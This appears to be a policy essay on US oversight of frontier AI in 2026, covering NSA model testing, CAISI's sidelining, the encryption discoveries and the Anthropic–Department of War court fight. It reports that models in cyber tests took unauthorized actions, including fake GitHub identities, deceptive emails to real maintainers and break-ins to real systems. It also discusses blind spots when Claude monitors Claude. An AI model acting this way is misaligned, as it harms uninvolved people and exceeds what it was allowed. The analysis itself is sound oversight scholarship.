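*NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 27 August that the agency's deputy director wanted access to every model but didn't say which companies were taking part. Access to every model would go well beyond the order, which offers the government access only to covered models, and only if their developers agree. The NSA has a practical reason to want this, since it can't be sure that a model falls below the threshold without testing it. But the same access would also be useful to an agency looking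 for new hacking tools.

### What happened to the civilian testers

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was already testing models when Trump signed the order. The Department of Commerce had told it to work with the intelligence agencies on evaluations. NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let CAISI examine models before release. In May 2026 the department removed details of these agreements from its website without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

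On 9 June The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while they implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a fight inside the White House over who should review models and how much the public should see. The Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to the White House on 26 June asking it to let CAISI publish where possible. He argued that CAISI's public reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe models. He also praised the NSA's expertise and wanted it to work with CAISI.

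CAISI published at least one more assessment. In July, it and Britain's AI Security Institute released preliminary findings on Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyber attacks during the tests. In an August letter, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) cited that assessment but complained that CAISI had stopped reporting on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. By November, CAISI had stopped publishing altogether, ABC News reported.

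CAISI's leadership was also unstable. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took charge in April, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. After the centre's staff began reporting informally to the White House, critics feared political interference with its findings, though others thought being closer to the president might bring it more money and attention.

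This does not mean that the NSA simply took over CAISI's influence. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the disputed Anthropic model days before it went offline in June, but that the testing hardly affected the decision. The outcome depended more on a struggle between Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders. There is also no public evidence that the NSA's technical judgement settled the outcome.

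### An intelligence chief leads the task force

In October, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead the AI task force, less than three months after Clayton's Senate confirmation hearing. The task force's members also include Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, and Trump said the group would reach out to consumers, religious organizations and AI companies, the Associated Press reported.

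Jim VandeHei, a co-founder of Axios, thinks the NSA's work on unreleased models "almost certainly" influenced Clayton's appointment, because Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies. This is a reasonable guess, but Clayton's experience as a regulator is another possible explanation. He chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission during Trump's first term, and much of the task force's work has been closer to regulating large companies than to espionage.

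### The encryption discoveries

Encryption scrambles data so that only the intended recipient can read it. It protects bank payments, private messages and government secrets. On 2 December 2026 the NSA announced that leading AI companies had told it about discoveries that affect the security of some encryption now in use, according to PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). The agency urged organizations to move quickly to newer standards.

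Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies wrote that the weaknesses weren't an immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the newer standards. The companies had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the coordinated statements as an attempt to calm fears after conflicting warnings had rattled markets.

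In a more dramatic account, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported on 6 December that the discoveries had alarmed the NSA and that the Trump administration had asked the companies to pause this line of research, partly because officials feared that China would steal the results. He couldn't establish whether all the companies had complied. He also wrote that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down, and that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". He compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime.

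The NSA disputed the reports of a pause on 8 December, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). The table separates publicly confirmed claims from those that rest on VandeHei's account.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| AI companies found weaknesses in some encryption and told the government | The NSA, Anthropic and OpenAI, on the record |
| The companies consulted the government about what to disclose | Anthropic and OpenAI, on the record |
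| Officials asked companies to pause some of the research | VandeHei, without a named source; the NSA disputes reports that it asked |
| The NSA sometimes slows unreleased models | VandeHei, without a named source |
| The administration rejected or pulled back several models | VandeHei, without naming a source or the models |

VandeHei wrote that "the Trump administration" made the request, so his account and the NSA's denial could both be accurate if a different office asked. The companies don't mention any request in their joint statement. They argue that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, a point they attribute to the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser. This might be a reply to officials, but Goldwasser had made the argument publicly that week, so the companies may just have been joining a public debate.

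The claim about several models is even harder to assess, because some restrictions were already public. *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, by Sy and Hudgins, covered the June case when it happened. Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model to users the government had approved, according to Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release*. If VandeHei meant only these cases, the regime was less secret than his article suggests. If he meant others, the public doesn't know what the models could do, which legal power officials used, or whether the companies complied voluntarily.

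A pause on research into breaking encryption could still be sensible. A stolen method would do the most damage before organizations had upgraded their systems, and Anthropic and OpenAI don't expect to finish upgrading theirs until the first half of 2027. Pausing until then would leave less for a thief to steal. But the NSA could warn everyone only because researchers had looked for weaknesses. A temporary pause on turning known weaknesses into working attacks is therefore easier to defend than a pause on looking for new ones. If officials did ask for a pause, nobody outside the discussions knows which kind they wanted.

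### The case for the NSA and the case for a civilian tester

The NSA has tens of thousands of military personnel, civilians and contractors at its Maryland headquarters. VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the best models thoroughly and cope with a sudden encryption crisis. CAISI receives $10 million a year from Congress.

The agency also has secret intelligence that a civilian tester usually lacks. Suppose a model finds a way into the control system of a power station. If the NSA knows that Chinese hackers have used the same method for years, the model adds little to the danger from China, although it might still help criminals. If the method is new to everyone, it adds much more. A tester without that intelligence couldn't tell which case applied.

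A secret test is also harder to cheat on. If officials published the questions, developers could train their models to do well or badly on them, and attackers might learn which targets worried the government. These risks justify hiding the questions but not the whole framework. Officials could publish the general rules, the number of models reviewed and the kinds of restrictions requested without revealing how to hack anything.

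Most of the NSA's staff don't test AI, so the agency's size is less decisive than it looks. Transformer reports that CAISI is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI. Congress could give such a team more money and security clearances for some of its members, but it would find it harder to remove the NSA's own interest in the results.

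When the NSA learns of a software flaw that the manufacturer doesn't know about, it can tell the manufacturer or keep the flaw secret and use it for spying. The agency reportedly exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years before warning the company. Hackers published the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw in April 2017, and a month later criminals used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across Britain. A model like Mythos could find thousands of such flaws, and the agency would have to make this choice for each one.

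The president has also told the security agencies to acquire the models that the NSA is judging. The Congressional Research Service notes that a memorandum Trump signed three days after the June order directs them to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff. This could distort the NSA's judgement in either direction. The agency might exaggerate a model's dangers to delay rivals' access to it, or be lenient towards a company whose products it relies on.

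The NSA's conduct in December counts in its favour, because it told everyone to upgrade even though weak encryption helps it read other countries' messages. But the public hears about a flaw only when the agency decides to reveal it, so this one case can't show how often the agency keeps one secret.

A civilian tester could publish its findings, which would let the developer object to mistakes and outside researchers try to repeat the tests. Nobody can check a secret score this way, and secrecy also makes it harder for testers to learn from their own mistakes. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of a bill to put a civilian agency in charge, wants oversight to be somewhere "it can be seen and questioned". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly argues for verifiable evidence over faith in institutions.

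Civilian testers are also better placed to look for dangers other than hacking. The classified benchmark measures only cyber abilities, so a model could score low and still mislead its developers or help someone make a biological weapon. The NSA has no special expertise in either danger. Under the White House Accord, auditors hired by the companies are supposed to examine some of these dangers, but they depend on the companies for their fees.

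CAISI's experience shows, however, that a civilian body isn't necessarily independent. The White House could remove its director and officials could silence it because no law set out its duties. It also belongs to a department whose main mission is economic growth. *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (Brennan Center, 2026) argues more broadly that cuts to agencies and susceptibility to outside interests have undermined trust in the administration's oversight of AI.

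A House bill would write CAISI's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million, and an earlier draft of a larger bill would have authorized $100 million. Transformer points out that money alone wouldn't make anyone listen to CAISI. Congress could require the NSA to send its conclusions to the civilian testers, who would add their own findings, publish what they safely could and hear the developer's objections. Some of the testers would need security clearances so they could question the NSA's secret conclusions instead of just passing them on.

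### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain already combines civilian testing with close links to its intelligence agencies. Its AI Security Institute, part of the government's science and technology department, tests models from American companies before and after release. Like CAISI, it has no power to block the models.

The British institute has much more money than CAISI. ABC News puts its annual budget at about eight times CAISI's, while Transformer, which counts a federal loan to CAISI, puts it at almost six times. Both comparisons imply that Britain spends roughly $80 million to $90 million a year on the institute. It also has more than three times as many staff. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published about GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the institute found and none that CAISI found.

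The institute has ties to Britain's intelligence agencies. In September 2025 the government appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, as the institute's interim director. The institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, and The Decoder relays a report that British intelligence services got access to Mythos through the institute. A civilian tester with such ties can draw on secret expertise, but it can also become a way for intelligence agencies to obtain powerful models.

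Unlike the NSA, the institute routinely publishes its findings, including embarrassing ones. In the summer of 2026 it disclosed that two models had taken 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during its cyber tests. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created fake identities on the software-sharing site GitHub and sent deceptive emails to people who maintain real software. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off important safeguards. It is now building better network controls and live monitoring, and other testers can avoid the same mistake. If a similar accident happened during a classified test in the United States, the public might never hear about it.

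Britain's main weakness is that most of the companies and their models are American. The institute can't compel Anthropic or OpenAI to share a model early, and the US government may now influence whether they do. When Axios asked whether foreign governments could be trusted partners under the August framework, the White House declined to comment and the British government didn't reply.

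## Who decides how the military may use a company's model

The security agencies that test frontier models also want to use them. In 2026 the Department of War and Anthropic fought over whether a company can sell the military a model and still forbid some uses of it. Two courts have ruled, one for each side, and neither ruling is necessarily final.

### From a contract to a ban

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the history, most of it undisputed. The Department of War gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the department's AI office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

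Anthropic's rules for military users were looser than its rules for commercial customers. By January 2026 they allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But they had always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a person deciding.

In autumn 2025 the department wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its own AI platform, and told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two exclusions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms in all of the department's contracts for AI services.

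Anthropic's Dario Amodei negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, and offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier. The military operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January then added to the distrust. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record said that Anthropic had raised concerns with the contractor Palantir about the role of Anthropic's technology in the operation. Michael wrote that the episode made him doubt whether the company would keep its software working. Amodei had told the department that Anthropic had no objection to this use.

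Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said no supplier would have a veto over the department. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

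At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Department of War and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation. He also barred every military contractor from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even activity unrelated to the military.

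The formal justification came afterwards. Michael finished a four-page risk memo on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." The next day, the department's chief information officer told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

### Why there were two lawsuits

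The law firm Jones Walker explains that Hegseth signed two designation letters on the same day, each under a different law. Anthropic challenged both on 9 March. It had to use two courts because Congress had given the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, sole power to review designations under the newer law.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence procurement law enacted after a 2010 Senate report | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
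| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a national-security system, maliciously add functions to it, or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage an information-technology product, maliciously add functions to it, extract data, or otherwise manipulate it |
| What the secretary must find | The exclusion is necessary for national security, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
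| Who gets notice | Congress | The supplier, in advance unless the matter is urgent |
| Court | San Francisco district court | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Struck down on 27 August 2026 | Upheld on 25 September 2026 |

Both laws concern what the government buys, directly or through its contractors. Suppose an aircraft manufacturer uses Claude to write military targeting software and to draft advertisements. Hegseth's announcement forbade both uses. The government retreated from this position in court, and JD Supra's *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit* advised contractors in April that they could do business with Anthropic again, except for work on the department's covered systems. Under that advice, the manufacturer could use Claude for the advertisements but not for the targeting software.

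The wider ban was a far greater threat to Anthropic than losing its contract. The company estimated that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and more than 100 business customers contacted it because they were worried about being associated with Anthropic.

### Judge Lin's finding of retaliation

Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. Her main finding was that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its speech.

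To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that the Constitution protected its speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

Officials themselves supplied much of the evidence about their motives. In his announcement, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". In his memo, Michael cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. The government argued that Anthropic's refusal of the contract terms would have been enough on its own. Lin replied that the department had accepted the same restrictions for two years, and that nobody in the record had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public.

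The memo was also wrong about the technology. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a battle. But the company gave undisputed evidence that it can't alter a model or shut it down once the department has installed it, and can't see what soldiers ask it. A new version has to pass the department's tests before it replaces the old one. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might hide something in a future version. It conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands, so its case against Anthropic in particular depended on distrust of the company.

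Lin thought the government's behaviour showed that it didn't really fear sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to use a law meant for essential suppliers, Michael had kept negotiating after the designation, and officials were soon discussing how to use Anthropic's Mythos model. The first point is weak, because a supplier can be both essential and dangerous, like a fuel company that might cut off an army in wartime. The other two are much stronger, since officials who expected a company to sabotage its software would hardly have kept negotiating with it or discussed using its newest model.

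Lin also held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond, which could have corrected the mistake in Michael's memo. She found that Hegseth had broken the procurement law. The record did not show which less intrusive measures the department had considered.

Lin was worried about the implications of the government's position beyond this case. At the hearing, she asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and the lawyer wouldn't answer yes or no. But she didn't require the department to buy anything from Anthropic, and wrote that the department was free to choose its own AI supplier.

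### The D.C. Circuit's 2–1 decision

The judges in Washington were more reluctant to intervene, and in April they refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. They contrasted the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the danger of a court managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

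Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), case No. 26-1049, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. The 2018 law at issue covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. In the majority's view, Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. Katsas accepted that the company meant well, but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

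The majority noted that Claude's restrictions had stopped government users more than once. Lin's order describes a case from 2025, when the ordinary commercial model refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. Lin found no sign that the agency suspected malice, but under the majority's reading malice doesn't matter.

Anthropic gave evidence that it can't switch off an installed model. Katsas replied that the military can't use AI systems "trapped in amber" and will need newer versions, each of which the company shapes through training. This is a better argument than the one in Michael's memo. The department can test a new version before installing it, as Lin pointed out, but tests might miss a refusal that occurs only in a rare battlefield situation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of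 Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's fear of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

The majority also rejected the argument that Hegseth should have tried a milder measure. It held that he could reasonably choose "a clean break" because checking every use of Claude by every contractor would have been slow and uncertain. It also held that the lack of warning to Anthropic did not matter, because the company had since presented its objections and Hegseth had turned them down on 3 June. The majority agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety as free speech, but found that the department had acted because the company refused an essential contract term.

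Lin had rejected that explanation a month earlier on much the same evidence. The two rulings on supply-chain law are compatible, since the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with her conclusions under the older law's narrower definition. The findings about motive are much harder to reconcile, although Lin was also judging the public bans by Trump and Hegseth, which contained the most openly hostile language.

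Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" together with the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that it meant deliberate subversion and deceit. In her view, Congress hadn't written the law to punish "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

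The majority has a good point about "any person", since the 2010 law's definition requires an adversary and the 2018 law's doesn't. Its reading of "manipulate" is less convincing because it would let officials treat nearly any AI company as a supply-chain risk, since these companies routinely train their models to refuse some requests. Henderson's focus on deceit also fits the military's practical problem better, because commanders can plan around a restriction they know about. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the court for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements described different threats.

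On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request. The court hadn't decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would grant the request. Morse points to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

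The government appealed against Lin's temporary March order, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, the government was expected to appeal against her August decision too. The second designation remains in force. Michael said Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk for the department and the defence industry, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

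### What OpenAI and xAI accepted

At the February meeting, Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. By then, Elon Musk's xAI had agreed to let the military use its Grok models in classified systems for all lawful purposes.

OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of the ban on Anthropic. It accepted use of its models for "all lawful purposes", but said that the contract reflected limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. These limits relied heavily on existing law and department policy. OpenAI also kept its own safety software around the model, and a few days later it announced additional wording that prohibited deliberately using its systems to spy on Americans.

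In an internal memo that The Information published, Amodei called the safety layer in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He was attacking a competitor that had just gained from his company's loss, which is a reason to discount his view somewhat. But a company that forbids a use outright keeps that limit if the law changes or turns out to have a gap, while a company that forbids the use only as far as the law already does may lose it.

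OpenAI's deal also raises a problem for the D.C. Circuit's reasoning. If OpenAI's safety software can block a soldier's request, OpenAI can "deny" a function of its product just as Anthropic can. Yet the department welcomed OpenAI and designated Anthropic. Under the majority's definition, the practical difference between the two companies is whether officials trust them and like their terms.

Some employees of rival companies sided with Anthropic. OpenAI and Google staff filed a brief in the D.C. Circuit in a personal capacity. In San Francisco, 38 people from major AI companies told Lin that the government's actions would discourage experts from debating the technology's dangers. They were a tiny fraction of the industry's workforce, but they were helping a competitor whose exclusion could bring their own companies more business. Trade associations of government contractors told Lin that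 their members feared similar treatment.

### Should a supplier be able to refuse?

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank aligned with Trump, filed the only outside brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit. Joel Thayer of AFPI accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but he doesn't think it should be able to embed itself in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces but have no such power over Amodei. The court's majority took a similar view, stating that the president and the secretary must decide "how best to balance the competing risks" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

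The argument is strongest when the military already depends on a model. Michael claimed that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the exclusions. No commander would want to do this during an attack. The government also feared that Anthropic would add restrictions later. The government's lawyer told the judges in May that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

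But "veto" overstates the power Anthropic had. Its two exclusions were promises in a contract, and it had no technical means of enforcing them on the department's systems. It also couldn't see whether the department was keeping to them. Anthropic could have objected if it learned of a breach, but it couldn't have stopped an operation. The restrictions it trains into Claude are separate and can make the model refuse a request even if the contract allows it.

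Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued that the department could decline to buy a model that didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). This is a good answer while several companies sell comparable models. If one company were far ahead, or if all of them excluded the same use, a refusal would start to work like a national policy that nobody had voted for. The small number of suppliers also makes government punishment more dangerous, because frightening three or four companies would be enough to end refusals.

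Elected government also includes Congress, which hasn't passed a law specifically on either of the uses that Anthropic excluded. Under "any lawful use", older laws and the department itself therefore determine much of what is allowed. Agencies can buy Americans' location records and other personal data from commercial brokers, often without a warrant. Human analysts could never read all of this data, but an AI system could combine it into profiles of millions of people. Amodei told the department that AI makes surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address".

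No federal statute bans fully autonomous weapons. Defense Department policy requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but the department can rewrite that policy. A supplier that agrees to "any lawful use" therefore accepts limits that its customer can partly change.

Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mainly because Claude isn't reliable enough for them yet. A developer probably knows more about this than its customers do. An aircraft manufacturer knows the speed at which a wing may break, and the air force would be foolish to ignore its warning, but the air force still decides whether a mission justifies the risk. Anthropic wanted its warning to bind the customer, and technical expertise alone doesn't justify that. The best additional justification is that the people who might die from a mistake or be watched by the government have no say in the contract.

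Even so, a company's terms of service are a poor way to protect them. The terms bind one supplier, which can drop them when it needs the money, and the department can go to a competitor. A law against either use would bind every supplier and take the decision away from executives. Until Congress passes one, a company's refusal can at least slow the department down and make the public aware that there is something to debate, as it did in this case.

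### What a company can refuse after the rulings

Neither court said that the government can force an AI company to sell to the military, and no judge has decided whether the Defense Production Act allows this. A company that does no military work is therefore safest, although the Act could still put it at risk.

A company that offers its model with exclusions has less protection. The department can reject the offer, as even Lin accepted. Under the D.C. Circuit's decision, it can also shut the company out of other contractors' work for the department without having to show any bad motive. Lin's ruling is still an obstacle to a government-wide ban or a boycott by contractors in their private business. It also protects a company that criticizes the government, but a future secretary could avoid Hegseth's mistakes. Retaliation would be much harder to prove if officials said nothing in public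 and cited only the contract term in their memo.

Accepting "any lawful use" might not protect a company from a designation like Anthropic's. Its model might still refuse some lawful requests because of its training, and the D.C. Circuit's reasoning about manipulation would apply to those refusals too. The government told Judge Lin it was worried that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of what the contract allowed. Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic couldn't have avoided the designation by signing.

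## How each arrangement finds and corrects its mistakes

If the designation was a mistake, institutions outside the Department of War can still undo it. The D.C. Circuit may rehear Anthropic's case, and Congress could rewrite the procurement law whatever the judges decide. Other decisions about frontier AI are harder to undo, and the difficulty depends partly on who makes them.

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that political thinkers should assume rulers will often be bad or incompetent, and ask how institutions can stop them from doing too much damage. He thought that political thinkers since Plato had been wrong to ask who should rule instead. He considered a government democratic if people could remove it without bloodshed. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch extends this test to policies, arguing that good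 institutions make it easy to discover that a policy is mistaken and to drop it peacefully.

Much of the debate about AI is about who should govern it. Aschenbrenner trusts the American state more than a chief executive, while Thierer trusts competing firms more than officials. But nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI safe, so whoever takes charge will make mistakes, and it matters a great deal whether anyone can correct them.

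Popper's test doesn't fit companies perfectly, because he was writing about governments. Directors can dismiss a chief executive and customers can leave, but criminals may use a company's model to attack a hospital that is neither a shareholder nor a customer.

### The four steps of correction

To correct a mistake, someone has to detect it and report it to people who can act. Those people must then decide to change course, and the change has to reverse the harm or at least stop it from growing. The table gives the main channel and the main obstacle at each step.

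| | Detect | Report | Decide | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Companies** | Rivals, customers and evaluators test models, but can't see most internal use | Staff and journalists speak out, but the company holds the evidence | Executives can act within hours, but delay costs them money | A company can switch off a closed model, but can't recall published weights |
| **Civilian regulators** | Inspectors can demand tests, but experts are scarce | They can publish findings, unless their superiors silence them | Courts can hear appeals, which takes time | Legislatures can amend rules, but industries adapt to the old ones |
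| **Security agencies** | Skilled staff use secret intelligence, but nobody outside can repeat their tests | Inspectors and congressional committees take complaints, but secrecy laws deter disclosure | Commanders can act quickly, but judges rarely overrule them | A new president can change policy, if voters know enough to demand it |
| **Centralized project** | Internal auditors look for flaws, but have no rival's model for comparison | Staff can warn Congress, but have no similar employer to go to | Leaders can stop all the work at once, but would be admitting a national failure | Elections can replace the leaders, but no other project can take over |

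Competition is best at exposing mistakes that bother paying customers. If a company's model writes bad code, customers soon complain, but they may never notice that the same model helps criminals. They also can't judge models that a company uses only for its own research.

A civilian tester can find such mistakes and publish them, as Britain's AI Security Institute did with Mythos 5's unauthorized actions. These occurred in nine of 43 test runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer gives models internet access by default. Anthropic published its study in October, alongside an independent report, so outsiders learned about both the model's behaviour and the tester's risky method.

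But civilian bodies are easy to weaken, as CAISI's halted reports showed. In *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, Wallsten (2026), an economist at the Technology Policy Institute, notes that politicians dismantled and repurposed CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, in less than two years. He also worries about rules that outlive their usefulness. In a slow-moving field, a bad regulation is expensive but correctable. When technology moves fast, investors and skilled workers can adapt to a premature rule until it is hard to remove. Waiting also has a drawback, because the industry gains political power while legislators are still learning.

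Reporting mistakes is the weakest step in the security agencies. An employee who finds a fault in the NSA's secret benchmark can go to an inspector general (a watchdog inside the government) or to the intelligence committees in Congress, but could go to prison for giving classified details to a newspaper. President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, including the Pentagon's. Voters can remove the president, but a secret testing policy is unlikely to affect their vote because they won't know about it.

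No centralized AI project exists, so the evidence comes from other state programmes. In January 1986, engineers at a contractor advised against launching the space shuttle Challenger in cold weather. Managers overruled them and seven astronauts died. A presidential commission held public hearings and published the cause within five months, and NASA redesigned the faulty part before flying again. The government corrected its mistake, but only after a disaster that millions of people saw. In a secret AI project, managers could overrule a similar warning and no public inquiry might follow.

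### When more actors help and when they hurt

Suppose three testers examine a model and each misses a certain dangerous flaw 20% of the time. If their misses are unrelated, all three miss it 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time.

Now suppose half of each tester's misses have one shared cause, such as a document that the developer withheld from all of them. That cause makes all three miss the flaw 10% of the time. In the remaining 90% of cases, each tester misses it about 11% of the time, and all three miss it about 0.1% of the time. The overall chance that all three miss the flaw is therefore about 10%, more than twelve times as high as before. Adding more testers affected by the same cause can't bring it below 10%.

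Shared causes are common in practice. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in 2026 in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during hacking tests. One outside partner had built all the tests, and a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet although their instructions described a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Later, while gathering material for an outside evaluator, the company came across transcripts that the search had missed. These led it, in August, to the fourth incident, which had happened in January.

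The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. It used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. This was probably the only practical way to read so many, but if Claude tends to overlook some kind of misconduct by Claude models, the review would have tended to miss it too.

Adding developers has the opposite effect, as explained in the argument for fewer AI projects. If five developers each have an independent 5% chance of making a disastrous error, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Adding actors reduces risk when only one has to succeed, as when any tester can raise the alarm, but increases it when any one of them can cause a catastrophe, as developers can.

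A real system has both developers and testers, so the next table combines the two sums, on the assumption that developers fix every flaw a tester finds.

| Developers | Testers examining each | Chance that a disastrous error gets through |
|---|---|---|
| One | One | 1% |
| One | Three, with unrelated misses | 0.04% |
| Five | Three, with unrelated misses | 0.2% |
| Five | Three, with half their misses shared | 2.5% |

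On these numbers, one developer with several independent testers is safest. But a secret national project would struggle to admit several testers, and with only one it would be five times as dangerous as five companies with three independent testers each. If the companies' testers share a blind spot, the national project is the safer of the two. Merging the companies therefore looks much better if supporters of the merger can say who would inspect the project and whom those inspectors would answer to.

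The calculations leave out what developers learn from errors that aren't disastrous. When one of several developers has a small accident and publishes an account of it, the others can avoid repeating it, whereas a single developer can learn only from its own accidents.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic was gathering the transcripts for METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit evaluator in Berkeley, California. METR has also worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and the companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. Its reviews of Anthropic are the most detailed evidence from 2026 of how well outsiders can correct an AI company.

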